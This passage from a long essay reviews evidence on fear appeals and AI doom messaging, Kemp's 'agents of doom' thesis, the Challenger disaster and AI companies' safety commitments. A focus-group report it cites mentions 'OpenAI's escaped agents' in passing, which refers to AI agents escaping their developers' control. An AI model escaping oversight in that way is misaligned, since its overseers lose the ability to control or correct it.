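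| Condition | Average effect | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| The message included an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 92 |
| It did not | 0.21 | 154 |
| It asked people to do something once | 0.43 | 82 |
| It asked them to do something repeatedly | 0.21 | 166 |
| It stressed that the harm was severe and could happen to them | 0.39 | 78 |
| It stressed only that the harm was severe | 0.23 | 125 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which frightening messages reliably backfired. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05, with a margin of error from −0.34 to 0.24), though extra fear could still do some harm or some good. A speaker who goes from "this is very dangerous" to "this will kill your children" probably gains little.

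Only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of how afraid people felt. The rest show the effect of frightening content, but not whether it made people afraid. Dolores Albarracín, one of Tannenbaum's co-authors, made this point in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), and advised against relying on fear alone. She thought teaching people the skills they need to change would work better in most situations.

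### Warnings that leave people nothing to do

According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, critics think frightening messages trigger defensive reactions, and Gerjo Kok and colleagues concluded that such messages work only in very rare cases. An earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok had found negative effects. For warnings of doom, the most important criticism is the prediction that frightening messages backfire when people feel unable to act.

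Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this prediction and rejected it, because messages without an efficacy statement still had an average effect of 0.21. But a message that omits the statement doesn't necessarily leave people feeling helpless. Someone who reads about the dangers of tetanus may already know she can get an injection. The samples with and without the statement also came mostly from different experiments on different topics.

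Experiments that vary efficacy while keeping the threat the same are more informative, and several in the collection support the critics. In a 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella, the frightening message had almost no effect on people who got little reassurance about efficacy (−0.01) but a large effect on those who got more (0.81). In Smalec and Klingle's study of people with bulimia, the corresponding effects were −0.60 and 1.40, though with only 22 people in each comparison. In an experiment by Ordoñana and colleagues, the efficacy message made little difference. Low efficacy therefore often removes the benefit of a frightening message. It may sometimes make the message harmful, but the clearest cases of harm come from tiny samples.

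A speaker who says that AI will kill everyone and nobody can stop it goes further than leaving out advice, because she is telling her audience that nothing works. Health campaigns hardly ever do that, so the average of 0.21 may be too high for this kind of message.

Most of the experiments also dealt with dangers that a person can reduce on her own. Of the 248 samples, 202 concerned health. A smoker can quit alone, but a voter who fears AI can make a difference only if many other people also act. A 1965 experiment by Powell offers weak evidence that this difference matters. A threat to the listener's family had a large effect (0.84), while a threat to the nation had practically none (0.01), but each comparison involved fewer than 30 people.

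Frightening content can also strengthen a false belief. *Misinformation lingers in memory* recounts an experiment in which Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to persuade them that vaccines are valuable. The pictures increased belief in the false link between vaccines and autism.

### A gloomy message in 63 countries

Climate change is a better comparison for AI, because it threatens everyone and no individual can stop it. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) took eleven messages and exercises proposed by experts around the world and tested them on 59,440 people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. One was a "doom and gloom" message, which presented scientific facts about the effects of climate change in a way meant to arouse negative emotions. The experimenters randomly assigned each person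 to one of the eleven or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

Everyone then answered questions about climate change and could take on a tedious task. Each page of it showed 60 numbers, and participants had to find those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For every page they completed, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree. The gloomy message had different effects on the four outcomes:

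| Outcome | Measure | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Four statements, rated 0 to 100 | No more than 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policy | Nine statements, rated 0 to 100 | No more than 2.6 points on average |
| Willingness to share a fact about climate on social media | Yes or no | 12.1 percent more sharing, the most of any message |
| Tree planting | Pages completed, 0 to 8 | Fewer pages |

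Believers and doubters responded differently, which the averages don't show. Among people whose belief in climate change had been low or moderate, the gloomy message seems to have reduced support for climate policy, though Vlasceanu and colleagues had to estimate these prior beliefs because they had not asked about them. The message still made doubters more willing to share the fact about climate. An activist who judged the message by how widely people shared it would therefore think it a great success and might not notice that it was putting off the people she most needed to persuade.

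The fall in tree planting is the closest the experiment comes to evidence of demoralisation. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that a message about enormous consequences may make planting a few trees seem futile. But they also noticed that the four interventions that reduced tree planting took the longest, so people may have run out of time or patience. Two of the four were not gloomy. One invited people to work with others. The other had them write a letter to a child about what they were doing for the planet, and despair is unlikely to explain why that reduced tree planting.

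When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, and five of the other interventions, not including the gloomy message, now appeared to increase tree planting. None of the four outcomes measured hope or efficacy, so the experiment can't show whether the people who stopped early were discouraged or just tired.

None of the eleven interventions increased tree planting before the adjustment, so gloomy messages were not the only ones that failed to inspire effort. In a later comparison of climate messages, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that telling people the size of their carbon footprint, a method the EPA promotes, did not motivate them to change their behaviour either.

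People are also poor at predicting these effects. In a related study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the American results. The academics predicted changes in belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group predicted changes in behaviour better than a simple rule such as "nothing will work". This is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of confident claims that doom talk paralyses people or spurs them to act.

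### Extinction and the present harms of AI

Some critics of AI warnings fear that people will act on the wrong danger. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that other risks were as important and much more urgent. They wanted less public alarm over ambiguous projections and more discussion of what to do, since the future of AI was still within people's collective control. This amounts to asking for more of what fear researchers call efficacy.

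A *Nature* editorial made a similar complaint, calling "fearmongering narratives" unconstructive. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the question of extinction had by then reached the White House and 10 Downing Street.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction makes people worry less about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Each participant read five news headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: existential risk, immediate risks or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content rather than tone.

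The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower ratings of the immediate risks, as would be expected if worry about extinction had replaced other worries. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

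One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious the immediate harms would be by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, and it disappeared when they repeated the measurement with a larger sample in the third experiment.

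People in all groups considered the immediate risks more likely than the existential ones. This is fairly good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make ordinary readers forget about deepfakes. However, respondents can rate both dangers as high as they like, while a minister with one bill to pass or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. The critics were at least as worried about those choices. An experiment in which people divided a limited sum between the two kinds of risk would come closer to testing the claim.

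### Hope, fear and support for AI rules

Experiments that measure hope, fatalism or willingness to work on safety after a warning about AI seem to be rare. One of the few that come close is *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a study of 1,200 Americans posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. It compared people given a frightening article about existential risk from AI, a hopeful one or a mixture of the two with a control group. The frightening article raised estimates of the risk the most. In that group, 9 percent gave the highest possible rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

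All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one had the largest effect, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and were more inclined to think regulation would work, which probably explains part of its lead. The frightening article had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The frightening and hopeful articles also made people more willing to look for information about the risk and discuss it.

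People who had just read a frightening article wanted more action than the control group did. Critics who say such messages demoralise people would have predicted the opposite. But supporting an agency in a survey takes no effort, and the study did not follow people long enough to see whether any of them acted.

Larger claims about AI warnings rest on weaker study designs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that concerns about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. This fits the earlier finding that warnings work better when people can see that the threat could affect them. But mobilising people over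 jobs may produce laws about jobs, which would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

The consulting firm Engagious reached a conclusion more encouraging to people who warn about AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. The firm recommends starting with problems people already see, such as job losses and harm to children, then moving to OpenAI's escaped agents and the attack on Hugging Face, and ending with future catastrophes. It believes this order builds support for safety rules among all four groups. Focus groups can show which words annoy people, but they are too small and artificial to show how a message would affect a whole country.

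*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of 89 people before and after a public event at Harvard. Their average estimate of the existential risk from AI rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and they agreed more strongly that the risk should be a global priority, which suggests they did not think the problem was hopeless. The study had no comparison group, and because most participants were already very worried when they arrived, it can't show how sceptics would react.

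The larger studies tend to be about the economy. For example, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy on their knowledge of AI and automation and the economic effects they expect. The obvious next step would be an experiment of that size on catastrophic risk that asks about hope and gives people a real chance to volunteer or donate.

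### Young people's distress about the climate

A fifteen-minute experiment cannot detect distress that lasts for years. People who worry about that kind of harm often cite a 2021 survey by Caroline Hickman and colleagues of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 in each of ten countries. *International Conference on Population and Development (ICPD) Programme of Action* reports that 59 percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and that more than 45 percent said their feelings about it harmed their daily life. *How children make sense of climate change* reports that 56 percent of respondents in the same survey agreed that "humanity is doomed".

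These figures are alarming, and agreeing that humanity is doomed is closer to demoralisation than worrying is. But the survey does not show that warnings caused either response. Hickman and colleagues questioned people only once and had no comparison group of young people who had heard fewer warnings. Some respondents lived in countries such as the Philippines and India, where they may have seen typhoons or deadly heat themselves. *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults* links such emotions to both personal exposure and the knowledge that the climate is changing.

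Government inaction is another possible cause. In Hickman's survey, distress was correlated with the belief that governments were failing and with feelings of betrayal. *‘There’s no helpline’* reports interviews about mental health services in which some participants connected young people's hopelessness with mistrust of governments and a sense that nobody listened. That would make low efficacy more of a problem than the warning itself. But the causation could run the other way, since people who are already miserable may judge the government more harshly.

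Distress does not always stop people from acting. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* notes that intense anxiety can lead to paralysis, but that research increasingly links climate anxiety with action, especially when hope accompanies it. The paper describes a randomised trial of a short video for adolescents, so researchers evidently can test such effects on young people. To find out whether warnings cause lasting distress, they could randomly assign schools to different climate lessons and question the pupils again a year later.

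There is even less evidence about lasting fear of AI. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, says that warnings from prominent experts may strengthen people's fears about the future. This explanation is plausible, but the review does not test it.

### Warnings and investment

Huang's claim that doom talk scares off investment is about a different audience, and the spending figures seem at first to contradict it. Warnings about AI multiplied after the 2023 statement on extinction, but investment kept booming. Between 2023 and 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft more than doubled their combined capital spending, to over 400 billion dollars a year, much of it on data centres for AI.

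The warnings may still have reduced investment in AI. If spending doubled but would have tripled without them, they reduced it by a third. And as AI became more capable, critics had more to worry about and investors had more reason to buy, so warnings and spending would have risen together even if neither affected the other.

The total also doesn't separate out investment that makes AI safer, which is the kind Huang had in mind. If warnings shifted a company's budget from new products to safety research, total spending might stay the same or fall while safety improved.

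Warnings could even increase investment. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* repeats an argument that talk of existential risk among the wealthy intensifies investment in the digital economy. Andreessen's suspicion that worried developers are advertising their own importance implies something similar, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. Economists could compare the share prices of AI companies just before and after an unexpected warning. AI's abilities would change little in that time, so their growth would not affect the comparison, though it would measure what investors expect and not what they later spend.

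### One message, one afternoon

Huang objected to years of messages from every direction, while most experimenters show people a single message. Three older experiments in Tannenbaum's collection compared one exposure with several, and in all three the repeated message did worse. In Kirscht and Haefner's experiment, the effect was 0.22 after one exposure, 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three. Each group had about 30 people, so the decline could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that people respond to repeated warnings as they do to the first.

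Follow-up is usually short as well. In about 80 percent of the samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues list the timing, the experimenters measured the outcome on the same day. The effects were no smaller in the 27 samples with a delay of more than two weeks, which is mildly reassuring about persuasion but is not evidence about distress.

Most studies also rely on what people say they think or intend. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured whether people got vaccinated, and there the frightening version made no difference. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade 14,779 people. The models raised the share who signed real petitions by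 19.7 percentage points, but the messages that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. A warning could therefore change what people do without changing their attitudes, or the reverse.

The participants were also mostly students and ordinary citizens. More than half of Tannenbaum's samples were university students. There seem to be no experiments that give such warnings to executives, investors or senior officials. Researchers do survey people in power. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), for example, covers local officials in 2022 and 2023. But a survey of officials' opinions can't show how a warning would change those opinions.

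Under Witte's model, elites might react differently from students. The head of an AI company can delay a product or hire more safety researchers, so a warning should be more likely to make her act than to make her avoid the subject. That would support the claim that elite self-interest prevents catastrophe. But if she believes, as Suleyman did, that others will build the same system anyway, she may feel as little able to prevent the danger as a student does. The model then predicts that she will manage her fear by deciding the danger is exaggerated.

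## Studies of responsibility: who causes the danger and what blame does

Andreessen confuses causing a harm, being able to prevent it and deserving blame for it when he complains that people who warn of danger treat AI engineers as villains. Suppose a lorry's brakes fail and it kills a cyclist. The driver caused the death but perhaps could do nothing to stop it. The mechanic who approved the brakes could have prevented it, but how much blame he deserves depends on what he did. He deserves a lot if he skipped the inspection, and very little if he did it properly and missed a crack that nobody could have seen.

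### Kemp's case against a powerful few

Luke Kemp, a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), fits Andreessen's description better than most people who warn of catastrophe. In a 2025 interview with the Guardian, *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, he says that nuclear weapons, climate change and AI come from a very small number of secretive, rich and powerful groups, which he calls "agents of doom": the arms industry, the big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry. He denies that humanity as a whole or human nature is to blame. A CSER notice about one of his articles quotes him as naming "secretive, unchecked, power" as the source of all these dangers.

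Kemp gives most of his evidence in a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, and it is mostly about the climate. Ten countries account for over 75 percent of all past emissions. From 1990 to 2015, the richest 1 percent of people produced 15 percent of emissions, and the richest 10 percent produced 52 percent. Kemp also argues that a few companies are responsible for the weak political response. The fossil fuel industry paid scientists to cast doubt on the research and set up fake community groups. Since the 1980s, he says, Exxon has used an industry association to coordinate opposition to climate policy. He also says the idea that "we are all to blame" was partly a strategy by ExxonMobil and others to shift responsibility to consumers.

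Emissions figures are weak evidence that a small group is to blame. China and the United States, the two largest emitters, together have about 1.7 billion people. The richest tenth of humanity was about 630 million people in 2015, and Oxfam estimates that an income of about $38,000 was enough to belong to it, so it included many schoolteachers. The evidence about obstruction is much stronger, because a few companies paid for the campaigns.

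Kemp also argues from history, using a dataset of 300 states from the last five thousand years that Wismayer describes in *Humanity's Endgame*. Kemp thinks the first states grew up where rulers could seize a storable crop such as grain, monopolise the best weapons and stop people from leaving. He thinks the resulting hierarchies favoured people high in psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. On Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification, he adds that as power becomes more concentrated, decision-makers are better protected from a coming disaster and have more to lose from reform. This directly challenges the self-interest claim, which assumes that elites expect to suffer too.

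Kemp cites research by Peter Peregrine, who found that more inclusive societies coped better with ancient shifts in climate. This supports his claim about how concentrated power affects decisions, though inclusive societies may have differed in other ways that helped them. His claim about personality is harder to test, because nobody can measure the narcissism of a Bronze Age king and, as Kemp admits, nobody can give a corporation a psychological test. He asks listeners to imagine ExxonMobil as a person walking the streets, but this analogy, though vivid, isn't evidence about the people who work there.

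Kemp does blame those people. He advises anyone who could work for a big technology company, an oil company or an arms manufacturer "don't", and he compares the excuse that someone else would do the job to the reasoning of concentration camp guards. Hagens objected that he has friends at such companies and that a person could work in human resources at Exxon and do good outside work. Kemp answered that being a good parent or colleague doesn't outweigh knowingly contributing to global destruction. His accusation therefore extends from a few powerful groups to millions of employees, most of whom could prevent very little. On this point Andreessen's charge seems fair, at least against Kemp.

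### Whose emissions are they?

The best-known attempt to trace a global danger to named producers is the Carbon Majors database, which Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute first released in 2013. Its researchers multiply the amount of oil, gas, coal and cement that each large producer reports by the carbon dioxide released per barrel or tonne. They add smaller amounts for gas that the producer itself burns or leaks.

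InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* links 32 companies to over half of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement in 2024, down from 38 companies five years earlier. It links 81 producers to more than half of such emissions since 1750.

| Share of world fossil and cement CO2 in 2024 | |
|---|---|
| Five largest state-owned producers | 18.0% |
| Five largest investor-owned producers | 5.5% |
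| Saudi Aramco | 4.28% |
| ExxonMobil | 1.58% |
| Shell | 0.97% |

These figures support Kemp's view that production is concentrated, but most of the largest producers (16 of the top 20) are state-owned, not the Western companies he usually names.

The main objection to the method is that nearly 90 percent of the emissions in the database come from customers burning what the producers sold. If a German drives to work on Saudi petrol, the same tonne of carbon dioxide can be counted under Saudi Aramco in Carbon Majors, under Germany in a national inventory and under the driver in a study of household footprints. All three entries can be correct because the emission required the well, the road and the commute. We therefore can't infer a party's share of the blame from its share of emissions. Hagens put this more bluntly to Kemp, saying that the oil companies are the pushers and "we're the users".

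It also matters what would happen if a producer stopped. If ExxonMobil closed all its wells and its rivals replaced 70 of every 100 lost barrels (an illustrative figure), world emissions would fall by about half a percent. Hagens thinks that if Exxon and Shell disappeared overnight, the collapse could kill millions or billions of people. Kemp replied that nobody is asking for that, only for a slow move away from fossil fuels, and that the companies did all they could to prevent that move.

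Kemp replies by moving the argument from emissions to politics, where he has the better case. Exxon's managers had accurate forecasts from their own scientists and could have told the public. If they had, no rival would have cancelled the effect by pumping more oil. Emmett Connaire, who works on the database, says in DeSmog's *Just 36 Companies Drove Half the World’s Climate-Altering Emissions in 2023* (2025) that the top emitters are "some of the most obstructive actors towards climate policy". He thinks this undermines their defence that the world needs fossil fuels to grow.

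States also help cause the danger, often as owners of fossil fuel producers. In November 2025 a coalition of more than 80 countries proposed a plan for leaving fossil fuels behind, and InfluenceMap reports that Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and India were among those that blocked it. Gilliver (2026) writes that many of the most polluting state-owned firms blocked the plan, but governments had the seats at the talks.

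AI and nuclear weapons fit Kemp's thesis better than climate change does, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons and few companies can afford to train the most advanced AI. Engineered germs fit it less well. If a single person with a cheap DNA synthesiser could start an epidemic, as the professor at Suleyman's seminar feared, curbing a few powerful groups would not remove the danger.

### When competition produces the harm

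Kemp's main rivals among those who warn of catastrophe think that decent people can produce one that none of them wants. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote the most influential version of this view, "Meditations on Moloch". In *Moloch*, Ruby and Ravid define Alexander's Moloch as the personification of forces that push competitors into choices that leave them all worse off. No competitor can escape this trap alone.

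In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) gives the example of a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn 1,000 dollars a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm a dollar a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs 300 dollars a month, and if everyone runs one, everyone earns 700. But a farmer who switches his off will earn 999 dollars, while the others earn 699. The others then have the same reason to switch off theirs, and all the farmers can end up with nothing again. One reader concluded from the essay that much of what is wrong with the world is "the fault of no one".

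Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that the trap mostly disappears if people are 95 percent selfish instead of 100. In the fish farm example, 5 percent concern for others is too little. A farmer who switches off his filter gains 299 dollars and costs the others 999 in total, which he would count as only 50. To keep the filter on, he would need to give their losses about 30 percent of the weight of his own. But with 6,000 farms on the lake, 5 percent would be just enough, because his waste would harm many more people.

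By that reasoning, even a slight concern for strangers should stop someone from risking eight billion lives. But it won't stop him if he thinks a competitor would take the same risk anyway, because he expects his restraint to save nobody.

Kemp accepts that such traps exist but dislikes the name Moloch, which he thinks makes them sound too ethereal and too hard to overcome. He prefers "Goliath traps" because he thinks they don't catch everyone. In experiments, people who are allowed to talk to each other mostly avoid ruining a shared resource, and the economist Elinor Ostrom documented many communities that managed theirs for a long time. Kemp says the people most likely to betray the group are those high in the same three dark traits and those trained in economics or finance, who expect others to betray them.

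Kemp also points out that supposed rivals cooperate when it benefits them. He says that 3M and DuPont, though competitors, worked together to hide the dangers of their chemicals. The Israeli company NSO Group sold its phone-hacking software to Qatar and Saudi Arabia with official approval, and Kemp asks why it would do that in a pure arms race. These examples weaken the excuse that competition leaves companies no choice. But people in an experiment can usually see each other and have little at stake, while the leaders of two AI companies or two armies have much to gain by secretly breaking a promise.

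Many people who warn about AI share Alexander's view. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, each team cuts safety because the others might, not out of malice. Suleyman said the incentives to build large models were overwhelming. Andreessen's charge of excessive blame doesn't fit these people, and a critic could more fairly accuse them of blaming too little. Competition excuses a company for taking a risk because its rivals do, but not for fighting a rule that would remove this pressure by binding its rivals too.

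### The managers who did not gamble

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA to wait for a warmer day, but their managers overruled them.

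A presidential commission on the Challenger disaster found production pressure and broken rules, and journalists concluded that managers had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who was looking for an organisation that had broken its own rules, thought so too. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that NASA looked like "a typical case of misconduct".

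She examined the three most controversial decisions in detail and found that the supposed violations complied with NASA's rules. NASA's waivers, for example, were part of a formal procedure, though the commission had treated them as a reckless way to set requirements aside. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her conclusion that nobody was playing "Russian roulette". The engineers' analysis of the damage to the seals and the success of later flights had convinced people that it was safe to fly.

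In Vaughan's account, engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched. Each time they compared the new damage with what they had accepted last time, so a cautious standard in 1977 had become a very risky one by 1986 without anyone deciding to lower it. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. She concluded that the accident was a mistake, not misconduct. In a passage that Times Higher Education quotes, she says the attention to rule-breaking managers distracted people from how engineers and managers had together learned to carry on as if nothing was wrong.

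Vaughan's conclusion about blame is more open to dispute than her history. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, had warned in writing six months earlier that the seals could cause a disaster and kill people. The managers could have prevented the accident by waiting, and they had heard the argument for doing so. Vaughan answers that NASA expected engineers to support their arguments with numbers, and the Thiokol engineers had little data on cold weather. Even so, an honest mistake can be careless when a delay would cause few problems and the harm from going ahead is permanent.

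Later events support her view of the cause. NASA redesigned the joint and replaced managers, but in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and seven more people, after a piece of foam struck the wing. Foam had broken off on earlier flights, and NASA had gradually come to treat this as a maintenance problem. The investigators found much the same organisational causes as in 1986.

NASA's managers, like the bankers who misjudged their own mortgages, had strong reasons to avoid the disaster. If an AI company drifts in a similar way, someone looking for villains may find none and wrongly conclude that the company is safe.

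### Punishment and silence

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington and killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the news did not reach TWA's.

The American aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. So in 1976 it handed the scheme to NASA, which removes names before it shares a report. The regulator also agreed to waive penalties for most unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. NASA has since received more than two million reports.

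A 2001 change in Danish law gives a better idea of how much the fear of punishment matters. The law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from penalties when they reported their mistakes. They filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so it's unclear how much of the increase was due to the protection.

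Fear can also make a badly run organisation look safer than a well-run one, because its staff report fewer mistakes. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, found that well-led hospital units had more drug errors on record, the opposite of what she expected. An observer who didn't know the figures found that nurses in those units felt freer to admit mistakes. If the public condemns an AI company that publishes its accidents and ignores one that hides them, other companies will learn to hide theirs.

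Critics reply that without blame nobody is accountable. Safety specialists have tried to answer them by separating honest errors from reckless ones. The psychologist James Reason proposed that individuals should not be blamed if someone else with the same training would have done the same thing. His test works well for a tired pilot, but it fails when a whole industry behaves badly. It could excuse Lee Raymond for casting doubt on climate science, because another oil executive in his place might well have done so too.

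Pilots also have little to gain from hiding a fault that might kill them on the next flight. A company that earns money from a dangerous product may gain a lot by hiding the danger, and a promise not to punish the company gives it no reason to report. Denmark protects people who report and penalizes people who don't, which is probably a better model for companies than forgiveness alone.

### Does it help to name a culprit?

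Kemp thinks that identifying culprits helps bring about solutions, because a small group is easier to act against. This claim is partly about how the public responds, but few experiments seem to compare the same message with and without a named culprit.

The most encouraging evidence comes from anti-smoking campaigns. Starting in 2000, the American "truth" campaign told teenagers that cigarette companies were deceiving them. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared places where the advertisements ran more often with places where they ran less often, and attributed about 22 percent of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002 to the campaign. In an earlier study, they found that the campaign turned teenagers against tobacco, while a Philip Morris campaign telling them to think and not smoke did not. The two campaigns differed in style and sponsor as well as in whom they blamed, and neither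 study was about support for laws.

Experiments about climate change are less favourable to Kemp. Nick Obradovich and Scott Guenther asked people to write about how they caused climate change, either as individuals or collectively. Those who wrote about collective responsibility then gave about 7 percent more to environmental causes than a control group in one experiment, and about 50 percent more in another. Writing about individual responsibility had no such effect. So a version of "we are all to blame" can move people to act, whatever ExxonMobil's reasons for promoting it.

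People seem to resist blame that falls on their own group. Mo Jang had Americans read about excessive energy use by either Americans or Chinese people, and those who read about Americans were less inclined to accept that humans cause climate change. An accusation against AI engineers might therefore win over voters but alienate the engineers, whose cooperation matters more for technical safety. Researchers could test this by giving voters and engineers the same warning about AI, with one version blaming companies and another blaming competition, and measuring support for a specific law.

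### Are the warners serving themselves?

Optimists also assign blame. Huang told Axios that some companies hope the government will create "regulations to their advantage". He did not name any, but according to the article, critics make the same complaint about Anthropic and OpenAI.

Safety laws can give large companies an advantage over small ones. Suppose a law requires safety tests that cost every developer 5 million dollars a year. A company with 10 billion dollars in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on the tests, while a start-up with 20 million would spend 25 percent. The large company might welcome the law even if the tests were useless. If the law exempted small developers, they would have the advantage instead.

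Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach to studying existential risk serves elites who themselves contribute to the risk. They point out that billionaires and millionaires fund much of the field and often advise it, and that its main centres are at a few elite universities and around San Francisco. These ties are a reason to check which dangers and remedies the field neglects, but they don't show that its risk estimates are too high. Donors who made their money in technology might prefer lower estimates.

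Huang's charge is hard to test by whether a company asks for regulation, because a company that wants to be careful but fears its rivals and one that wants to shut its rivals out should both ask for a rule that binds everyone. The details of their requests should differ, though. Huang's suspicion would gain support if a company backed expensive paperwork for all developers but opposed limits that applied only to the largest systems, or if its concern about safety rose and fell with its lead over competitors. Internal documents describing a safety rule as a way to keep out start-ups would be stronger evidence. Huang's charge would be hard to reconcile with a company's support for outside inspectors who had the power to stop its most profitable release.

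Proving that someone has a selfish motive for warning about a danger doesn't settle whether the danger is real. DuPont stood to profit from the treaty that limited CFCs, but CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Such a motive also cannot explain everyone's concern. Muehlhauser and his colleagues at MIRI were warning about advanced AI by 2013, when they had no AI product to sell and there was hardly a market for anyone to protect.

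## The record of AI companies, 2023 to 2026

The leading AI companies are a current test of the claim that elite self-interest prevents catastrophe, because several of their heads say the technology could kill everyone, including them. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, cited "the possibility of existential risk" as a reason not to wait for problems before acting (*Governance of superintelligence*, 2023). In January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned of a "real danger" of civilisation-level damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

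If wanting to live were enough to make the leaders of AI companies careful, they would keep their safety promises even when nobody was checking. They would also accept delays that cost them money, without waiting for an accident.

### Promises to the White House

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting what they can and cannot do. Suleyman cited these commitments in defence of his company.

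*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who report flaws. Two researchers separately answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

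The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple came last with 13. The companies whose leaders talk most about catastrophe did well, which gives the self-interest claim some support. But these companies also build the most advanced models, so the commitments were better suited to them than to a firm like Salesforce. Inflection, which Suleyman had left for Microsoft by then, scored 37 percent despite being one of the first to sign.

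The companies' record on individual promises is much what we would expect if they cared only about this year's profit. All 16 had published what their models can do, which helps to sell them. But they averaged 17 percent on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief could use to run a copy, and eleven companies got zero. Only Google and Inflection had shown that they gave their safety teams real authority or resources.

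However, the scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but sensibly doesn't say how may score poorly. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that generate either. Wang and colleagues also criticise the White House for setting up no way to monitor the promises, and nobody knows what the companies would have done without making them.

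### Promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies agreed to publish safety frameworks that set limits on risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay within those limits. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework.

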